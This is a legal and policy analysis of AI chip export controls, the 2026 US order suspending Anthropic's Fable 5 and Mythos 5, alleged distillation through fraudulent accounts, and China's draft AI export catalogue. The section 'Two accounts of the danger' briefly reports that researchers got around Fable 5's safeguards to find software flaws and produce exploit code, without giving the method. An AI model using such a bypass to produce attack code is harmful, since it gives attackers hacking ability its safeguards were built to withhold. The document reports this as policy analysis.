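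### Whether it covers answers to local customers

The licence requirement doesn't distinguish between training a model and running it, and in the background section BIS refers to the "training or running" of advanced models. A Chinese company that only sells API access to Indonesians might still argue that the rule is about training, which BIS does emphasise in the summary. But if Alibaba rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to answer questions from shoppers in Jakarta, the data centre most likely needs a licence. BIS will decide these applications case by case and could approve this one, since serving shoppers looks less threatening than training the next Qwen.

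The rule depends on who gets the computing power, not on who made the model. DMS Lab, the Vietnamese host of Qwen models, is therefore not a covered customer if it has no Chinese parent. The same goes for Databricks when it runs Kimi. Even if an American cloud paid Moonshot a share of its K3 revenue, it would be hard to argue that the cloud was running its chips "for" Moonshot. BIS's examples concern models supplied to a Chinese company, not models licensed from one.

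Humain's Arabic model, which MiniMax developed for it, is a harder case. If MiniMax trained the next version on rented computing in Saudi Arabia equivalent to more than 758 H100 chips, the data centre might need a licence, even though the customer and the finished model were Saudi. Humain could avoid the problem by training the model itself, if it has the staff.

Serving customers is also easier to divide between sites than training is. Training needs fast links because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a chatbot can answer each shopper separately. Alibaba could rent 700 H100s in each of four countries, keep the sites separate, and assign each customer to one site. This would be somewhat less efficient, because Alibaba couldn't move requests from a busy site to an idle one without linking the data centres. BIS might also decide that shared software links the sites anyway,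 since the rule is untested on this point.

If BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers will have a reason to license their models to local hosts instead of running their own overseas services. That would help the host governments, because the logs would move to companies they can inspect. Washington would have somewhat less control over the trade, since the chips would serve a customer that the rule does not cover.

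### Was renting always illegal?

BIS claims in the rule that some renting was already illegal. It argues that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent has always applied if the Chinese company receives the chips, pays for them directly or indirectly, or is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

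The old and new controls therefore have different tests. For a data centre with H100s, they work out as follows.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by a Chinese company | Old control, as BIS now reads it (over half) | New control (over 12,000,000 TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 500 | Applies | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 500 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Does not apply | Applies |
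| 10,000 | 6,000 | Applies | Applies |

A small data centre with one large Chinese customer could therefore have a problem that a much bigger data centre avoids. It could also discover that its supplier had unknowingly been breaking the law for three years.

American trade lawyers doubt BIS's claims about past deployments. Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable", and Wiley says that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access. BIS's conduct is the best evidence for the lawyers' view. If it had believed in 2025 that selling chips for a data centre with mostly Chinese users needed a licence, it would have been odd to tell sellers only that training for Chinese companies was a warning sign. Its assurance in May 2026 that operators could keep using their chips is also hard to reconcile with its claims, although BIS limited this to operators who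 were otherwise following the rules.

Congress's actions raise further doubt about whether BIS can already regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats have sponsored a Senate version, but the bill has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed the extra power.

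But the bill is broader than the November rule, because it could cover many kinds of controlled technology, including chips inside the United States. BIS could therefore want the extra powers and still believe that it already had some power over chips sent abroad. BIS has also long been able to refuse an export because of what the buyer plans to do with the goods. Asking whether a Malaysian data centre will rent its new H100s to ByteDance is arguably a normal question about a buyer's plans.

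This argument is strongest for chips that have not yet left the seller. It is weaker for chips that have been in Malaysia for years, where BIS is in effect regulating a service between two foreign companies. It is weakest for the claim about past services, because BIS had advised companies in writing that such services were outside its rules. A court might well reject that claim and leave the rest of the rule in force.

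Few data centre operators are likely to risk a long dispute with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) over a Chinese customer. Those that want Nvidia's next chips need US approval, and a dispute could cost them more than the customer is worth.

### The Gulf and Huawei's chips

The Gulf states have needed American permission to buy restricted chips for longer than Malaysia and Singapore have. The October 2023 rules extended chip restrictions to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The rules partly aimed to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries.

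The US Commerce Department has attached conditions to these licences. In November 2025 it authorised Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At about 54,000 TPP per chip, each allowance is more than 150 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Humain could therefore exceed the threshold by renting less than 1% of its full allowance to a Chinese company.

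According to Holland & Knight, the new rule also requires a licence for the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. BIS's own summary, however, lists only the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

Section 744.24 doesn't stop a Gulf company from running a Chinese model for itself. Humain can offer humain-m3 on its American chips because the computing power is for a Saudi company. But Gulf companies need case-by-case approval for large chip purchases, so American officials could make a company's choice of models a condition of its next licence. That gives the United States more influence over Chinese models in Riyadh than over a copy on a few older chips in Manila. The new licence requirement names five countries, and the Philippines isn't one of them, though the Commerce Secretary can add to the list.

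Huawei's AI chips are the obvious substitute for Nvidia's. A data centre that used them would not need Nvidia's cooperation, and could probably rent to Chinese developers without an American supplier asking about its customers. But in May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US rules, because their makers may have used American technology without permission. It advised buyers to confirm with the supplier that the chips had the necessary authorisations.

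That warning seems to matter to governments that also want American chips. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The warning would matter much less to a company with no American suppliers or customers.

Supply was probably a bigger obstacle at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. That figure is now old, and Kessler had a reason to present the controls as working. But Chinese developers are short of chips at home, so Huawei would have to put foreign buyers ahead of domestic customers to supply many data centres abroad.

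The November rule could make this harder. It gives foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers fewer ways to show that a design is not a controlled data centre chip. China's own factories would then have to make more of the chips that Huawei wants to sell abroad.

### Enforcement and the first reactions

BIS cannot directly see who is using a rented chip. It depends on sellers to question data centres, on data centres to question their customers, and on customers to tell the truth about who owns them. The monthly reports for American companies in the five countries list the recipients, the chips and the quantities, but not the models that run on the chips. BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular sale needs a licence, which is quicker than changing the rule.

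The main US threat against a foreign operator is to cut off its supply of future chips. This works well against an operator that is expanding, but one that has all the H100s it needs and no other American business has less to lose. The rule also puts pressure on governments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tougher chip licensing or a lower status under US export rules, so Malaysia has much more at stake than any one data centre on its territory.

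The older controls have been difficult to enforce. American policymakers are scrutinising the data centre company Megaspeed over about $12 billion in reported deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. That case is partly about where the chips physically are, which should be easier to establish than who is using chips remotely and for what.

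BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale sees the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. If so, data centre operators can be even less sure how BIS, which still decides on the licences, will treat their applications.

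Law firms that advise chip companies and data centres responded within days. Morrison Foerster suggests that its clients comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. It also advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier and would also help a host government find the machines those customers use.

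Malaysia had begun to adapt before the rule appeared. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or ship them through the country, partly to avoid looking like a route to China. It also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports. The permit can stop chips from leaving Malaysia, but it does not prevent engineers in China from using them remotely.

The region's data centre companies have more to lose than their governments' cautious measures suggest. Some built their businesses on Chinese demand and now need licences for new chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. Those that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to persuade BIS to let them continue. If BIS refuses, they will have to choose between their Chinese customers and American chips.

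## How the United States controls access to its own models

The US government can restrict access to American models directly, while its chip rules affect Chinese developers through the hardware they rent. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a specific leading AI model.

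### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to protect computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop any foreign national from using either model. The company described the letter the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer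 Fane.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking is especially hard with an API, because the customer may be an American company whose software passes on questions from staff in several countries, and Anthropic would see only the company's account. Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use could violate the order too.

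On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Lutnick withdrew the order against Anthropic on 30 June. Both models became available again the next day, but Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations.

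### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the trick made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

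After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code. A foreigner whom the order barred from Fable 5 could apparently have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order didn't cover.

Anthropic chose and ran that comparison, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane, which represented a company that sued over the order. The government's best defence is that it may have feared what the trick could lead to. Mythos 5 is far better at hacking than Kimi K2.7, so a method that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public hacking capabilities it could not get elsewhere. Anthropic says nobody had found such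 a method.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, which tests AI for the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are consistent if CAISI tested the safeguards after the order, but then it is unclear what evaluation the government had on 12 June.

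Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it, and the text did not explain the danger. Commerce had cited a rule about foreign military intelligence without identifying any military intelligence use of the models. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order, and asked whether any unrestricted model, including open-weight ones, could do the same things.

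Lutnick's letter of 30 June says that under the settlement Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of these commitments remain undisclosed. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the order if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and it offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

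Anthropic says it has trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also interrupts more innocent programming work. It has also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, and it had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The US government therefore has some version of all four oversight powers over Claude. It gets to test the models early, hears about malicious use, can order a halt, and can prosecute a company that ignores the order. The testing is officially voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

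Politics may have played a part too. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A hospital in Manila that builds on an American model has to consider the developer's relationship with the White House as well as the quality of the model.

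### Whether answering a question is an export

The order extended the old idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technical drawings to an Indonesian engineer, US law treats this as sending the drawings to Indonesia, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. Commerce reasoned that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 released controlled technology in the same way, so Anthropic needed a licence. Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to a single company without publishing a rule first.

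The argument is weakest where it treats using a model as receiving its technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Its older advice that renting out computing power is not an export also covers cloud software, and Mayer Brown notes that this advice is still on the BIS website.

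The Commerce Department could reply that a model's answers can reveal its technology. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. According to Harvard Law Review, it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

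Rozenshtein also suggests that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This argument is stronger, but it would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, and the order covered every answer, including harmless ones. To defend a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

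Commerce's choice of legal authority was also odd. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to Canadians. Commerce also cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. The members of Congress asked whether it had followed that law's process for consulting other agencies and the public. Kessler answered in July that such letters didn't need other agencies' review.

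No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore use the same argument again, and a company would have to decide within hours whether to obey. Most would obey first and sue later, so weak legal grounds may not limit Commerce's power much in practice.

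### The control on weights

In January 2025 BIS issued a more conventional control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It added ECCN 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Exporting these weights anywhere would have required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* lists the 17 American partners that the rule treated more favourably, and none is in Southeast Asia or the Middle East.

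A control on weights fits export law much better, because the weights are themselves the technology. It would also not have restricted ordinary API customers. A business in Riyadh would have been affected only if an American developer had wanted to put a copy of its model in a Saudi data centre.

The same entry could have given Washington direct authority over some Chinese models, because it also covered certain closed weights produced abroad with American chip technology. If Alibaba had trained a large enough closed Qwen model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it might have needed a US licence to move the model's weights to Singapore or China. This would have been very hard to enforce, because an engineer can copy the weights without BIS knowing.

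Few Chinese models would have qualified anyway, because models with published weights were exempt and the threshold was high. Even if every chip that trained DeepSeek's V3 had run at its full 16-bit speed throughout, training would have taken about 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold.

BIS never enforced the control. Commerce did not rely on it in June 2026, though it was still in the regulations. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips deleted it. That rule therefore removed BIS's only formal claim over Chinese weights while tightening its restrictions on the chips that produce them. The deletion also leaves no published standard for when an American model becomes too dangerous to export. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could write one, using a temporary category it keeps for newly controlled items.

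### The developers' own limits, and copying

American developers also restrict who can buy their models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't serve. The ownership limit bars ByteDance's Singapore office from buying Claude but has little effect on locally owned companies in Singapore or Indonesia.

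These limits work only if the developer knows who its customers are. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities by systematically querying them. In February 2026 it claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

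Anthropic is well placed to notice thousands of linked accounts asking similar questions. But the records are its own, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it can't see what anyone did with the answers. Its evidence of the questioning is therefore much stronger than its evidence of copying. The White House science adviser's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers needs evidence about the training as well as the questioning.

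Sounding like Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence that a Chinese model was deliberately trained on their answers, because the web is full of text those models wrote. DeepSeek gave this explanation in *Nature* in 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it had collected contained some. This may explain scattered similarities, but not the thousands of false accounts that Anthropic alleges.

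Even successful copying would transfer only part of a model's ability. A model trained on another model's answers learns mainly about the subjects those answers cover, and the original developer's filters remove some of the most dangerous material. Copying could still narrow the gap between American and Chinese models at much lower cost than original research. The programmer in Jakarta would then get some of Claude's ability through Qwen or Kimi at a Chinese price, and an order to Anthropic would affect her only by making later copying harder.

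### What Washington can do about a Chinese API

If American officials decided that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous for anyone in Jakarta to use, they could write to Z.ai's company in Singapore, but they would have trouble finding anything in the service, apart from the chips, that US export law covers. The model comes from China, and Z.ai has published the weights, which probably puts them outside the rules altogether because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic might have used that exception.

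Z.ai is already on the Entity List, which is a reason for caution but doesn't forbid anyone to buy from it. Most customers, such as a shop in Jakarta that sends Z.ai its customers' questions, don't need a US licence. An engineering firm would need one to paste controlled American chip designs into its prompts, because it would be sending them to a listed company.

The list matters more to Z.ai's suppliers, who need to know whether its restrictions also cover Z.ai's foreign affiliates. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended the rule in November under a trade deal with China, as Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it was extended. When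 the rule is in force, a supplier has to treat an affiliate in Singapore much like the parent in Beijing. During the suspension, the supplier's obligations depend largely on whether BIS has listed the affiliate by name.

BIS has also used the list less. By July 2026 it had added no company since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the think tank CSIS cited by S&P Global. Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 while on the list. The restrictions may have slowed the company down, but they haven't kept it out of foreign markets.

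Financial sanctions would be harsher. The Treasury could freeze a developer's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The sanctions would not directly bind an Indonesian customer, but dollar payments usually pass through an American bank, and many foreign banks avoid sanctioned companies to protect their own access to dollars. Small customers might have no convenient way to pay. Large customers could pay in yuan, and anyone running downloaded weights would make no payment that a bank could block.

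Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to control "informational materials", and a model and its answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government could reasonably reply that its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Blacklisting Moonshot, as the Treasury Secretary has suggested, would test both this legal limit and how well banks enforce the sanctions.

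Import powers would have less effect. A 2019 executive order lets the government act against foreign technology that threatens American communications networks, and the government could perhaps use it to keep a Chinese API out of the United States. A procurement ban would cover what federal agencies buy, and possibly what their contractors use. An Indonesian company that supplies the US military might have to stop using Qwen for that work, but the ban wouldn't affect Indonesian companies that don't supply the US government.

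American cloud companies are the only part of the trade that the US government can command directly. If it ordered them to stop offering Kimi or GLM, their customers in Dubai could lose access as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. An informal request might be enough, because a company that depends on federal contracts and export licences has good reason to comply. But another host could offer the same open model the same day. Pressure on American clouds would probably move customers to Alibaba or local hosts and deprive the government of records it can now demand from American companies.

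### Whether the shutdown sent customers to Chinese models

CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the order against Anthropic let Chinese competitors gain ground. The argument is intuitive, since a customer who has lost an American model overnight might reasonably prefer a supplier whose models Washington can't switch off. There seem to be no figures from Southeast Asia or the Middle East to test it.

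In the best global data, however, Chinese models began their long run of weeks ahead of American ones on OpenRouter around the end of April, about six weeks before the order. The order can't have started that run, though it may have prolonged it.

There are also good reasons to expect a small effect. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 without opening a new account. Indonesian developers who choose the cheapest model were unlikely to be paying for Anthropic's most advanced one. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July just after it launched Kimi K3, and the launch explains the rush better than a shutdown that had ended two weeks earlier.

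The slower effect on how companies plan may matter more. Spencer Fane advises customers to ask suppliers for proof that they can switch to another model, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies may need open models they can own. Neither specifically recommends a Chinese API. A retailer in Jakarta could follow the advice by keeping a second American supplier, although the limits on GPT-5.6 that same month made this look less safe than before.

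Humain has promised a large open model on Saudi infrastructure, free of any foreign "control claim", to attract buyers who fear a repeat of what happened in June.

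## What China controls when its models go abroad

Chinese officials have far more direct power over these developers than American officials do, because the founders, engineers and head offices are in China. But China's rules for AI services protect people inside China, and its proposed export controls are mostly meant to keep technology from leaving the country. Neither does much to regulate how a Chinese model serves a shopper in Jakarta.

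### Services for the public in China

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *外资企业大模型落地中国* that under Article 2 they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public there.

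Inside China, the provider of a generative AI service is legally responsible for the content and may have to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that builds a product on a filed model can often use a simpler procedure with a local office. Foreign companies go through this process too. Mercedes-Benz and Volvo completed it in November 2025 for car assistants that run on ByteDance models.

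The Measures cover API sellers, which Article 22 counts as providers. DeepSeek's sales in Jakarta fall outside the Measures only because the users are not in China. Lawyers disagree about whether a service for selected business customers inside China counts as one for "the public", but this doesn't affect a service that nobody in China uses. The Measures would matter if the Jakarta shop opened its support tool to customers in Shanghai. Article 20 requires the regulator to have non-compliant foreign services dealt with by technical means, which in practice can mean blocking them.

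Most big developers sell both in China and abroad, so a foreign customer may well get a model that has been through a Chinese review. But the review is about a service for Chinese users, and the seller can run the same model abroad with different filters. A developer could also build a model only for foreigners, and the Measures would not require it to file anything.

Enforcement follows the same pattern. In 2025, penalties mostly concerned harmful content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. By June of that year, platforms directed by Shanghai's internet regulator had taken down more than 2,700 rule-breaking AI agents and blocked or removed over 820,000 pieces of content. A regulator that can do this could presumably make a Shanghai company change its overseas service within days, but no rule requires it to check that service.

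### What still binds the developer

Other Chinese laws apply to the company or its servers, wherever the customer is. Under 2025 rules that Mondaq describes, companies that run computer networks in China generally have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator about a fairly serious security incident. If hackers stole Indonesian customers' prompts from a server in Hangzhou, Chinese officials might know the same day, but those rules wouldn't require anyone to tell Indonesia.

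A separate guideline for generative AI classifies large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values" as serious incidents. In October 2025, China also added an article to its Cybersecurity Law that supports AI development but stresses ethics and risk monitoring. None of these measures requires a safety test before a model is sold abroad.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in the country from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If Indonesian police wanted to know what a suspect had asked DeepSeek, the company would need the Chinese government's approval to hand over any records stored in China.

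China's own agencies can obtain customers' data more easily, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Outsiders have no good way to count such demands, so they can't tell whether an agency has ever used the law to read foreign customers' prompts. The law applies most clearly to data on a server in Hangzhou. Its reach over Z.ai's service in Singapore depends largely on whether engineers in Beijing can log in to the machines, because an order to those engineers might be enough to get the data.

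### A draft and a duty already in force

China controls technology exports through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A company may not export a prohibited technology, and it needs a licence to export a restricted one. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the battery manufacturing technologies that China added in July 2025. CSET took that addition as a sign that China was confident it led the world in those technologies.

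On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

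These additions are still a draft. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), which the Korean law firm posted on 1 December, treats the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also describes the changes as proposed. Law firms sometimes post notes weeks after writing them, so this is only moderate evidence that the final Catalogue wasn't out by early December.

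The announcement also created a duty to register, and that part took effect at once. Until the revised Catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export a technology on the proposed list must first register with MOFCOM if they are:

- transferring ownership of it abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- letting a foreign person or company become its owner or actual controller
- doing anything else that MOFCOM specifies later

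Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October are also covered. The exporter reports who is receiving the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

The duty to register is separate from licensing, and companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the Catalogue that came with such a duty, and suggests that MOFCOM wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests could mean publishing a model or sharing code within a company group. Even if MOFCOM never refuses anyone, registration gives it a chance to learn about a sale in advance and contact the seller.

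### Which models the draft would catch

The most important entry for API sellers restricts the core technology of very capable large models. This means the weights, but also the source code, the design, saved versions from important points in training, and methods for training a model well or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 calculations to train
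- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of ability or use

The first figure matches the one in the abandoned American control on weights. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the highest was about 2 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. Four Chinese models had passed the size threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026).

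The size test catches models so much sooner because of how Chinese developers build them. The "2.4T" in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B stands for 2.4 trillion parameters in total and "A95B" for 95 billion active ones. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only those 95 billion to process each token. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at 6 × active parameters × training tokens. To reach the threshold, the number of tokens would have to be:

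10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

If such a model had used as much computing as the largest Chinese ones so far, it would have trained on about 35 trillion tokens, a fifth of that number. It would still have passed the size test before training started. By contrast, a model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10^26 calculations after about 8 trillion tokens. The calculation test would be reasonable for finding large models of that kind, but it misses models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which a country short of chips tends to build.

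A developer can easily avoid the size test by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion, already falls below the threshold.

The ranking test could still cover DeepSeek V4, and almost any other popular model. The draft refers to rankings by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but doesn't name any. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people around the world call the model. ChinaTalk points out that a place in the top ten on one measure might be enough, and that rankings often disagree. A cheap model that Indonesian programmers use heavily could qualify through call volume alone. Rankings also change every week, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the test as applying "at the time of export", so a model that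 needs no licence when a company starts negotiating its sale might need one by the time they finish.

### Sensitive data and hacking

Other entries depend on the model's training data. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and provided as services, and would restrict models trained on "important data". Both categories come from the Data Security Law. Core data concerns national security, the foundations of the economy or other vital public interests, while important data is a broader and less sensitive class.

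The restriction depends only on a model's training data, not on its importance. It is therefore much narrower than the ban on "core large models" described by a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

These entries can apply even if the data stays in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and sends only the weights to a foreign customer. The company could still need a licence for the weights.

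Two exceptions apply to important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully get from public sources. The other covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. For this second exception, the important data must not have substantially improved research and development in the field's core technology, the developer must have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not repeat the data in its answers. If the share is counted in tokens, 0.1% of 35 trillion is 35 billion, which is a lot of text, so these extra conditions probably matter more than the percentage. Neither exception helps a model that meets one of the three tests for size, computing or ranking.

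A foreign customer can't check any of this. A bank in Jakarta, for example, cannot find out whether a developer used data from a Chinese ministry, and the developer has little reason to tell the bank.

The draft would also prohibit exporting AI technology that creates malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would instead need an export licence if it scored above certain levels on benchmarks, because defenders use it as well as attackers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 might score high enough to need a licence, but its weights are already public, and the draft exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain.

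### API access and the weights behind it

In an official question-and-answer text, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced, MOFCOM says that a company doesn't export a restricted large model's technology by using the model to offer foreigners API access, a website, an app or online software. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The US Commerce Department took almost the opposite position in the Anthropic case, that letting a foreigner use a model could export its technology.

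The reasoning is sound for the weights, since an API customer never receives them. American lawyers made much the same argument against the order to Anthropic. Customers can still train a competing model on the answers, but the draft leaves it to the developers to prevent that.

MOFCOM treats moving the model itself differently. For a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, the draft would work out as follows.

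| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells API, website or app access | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts the weights on its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer or host | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
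| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |

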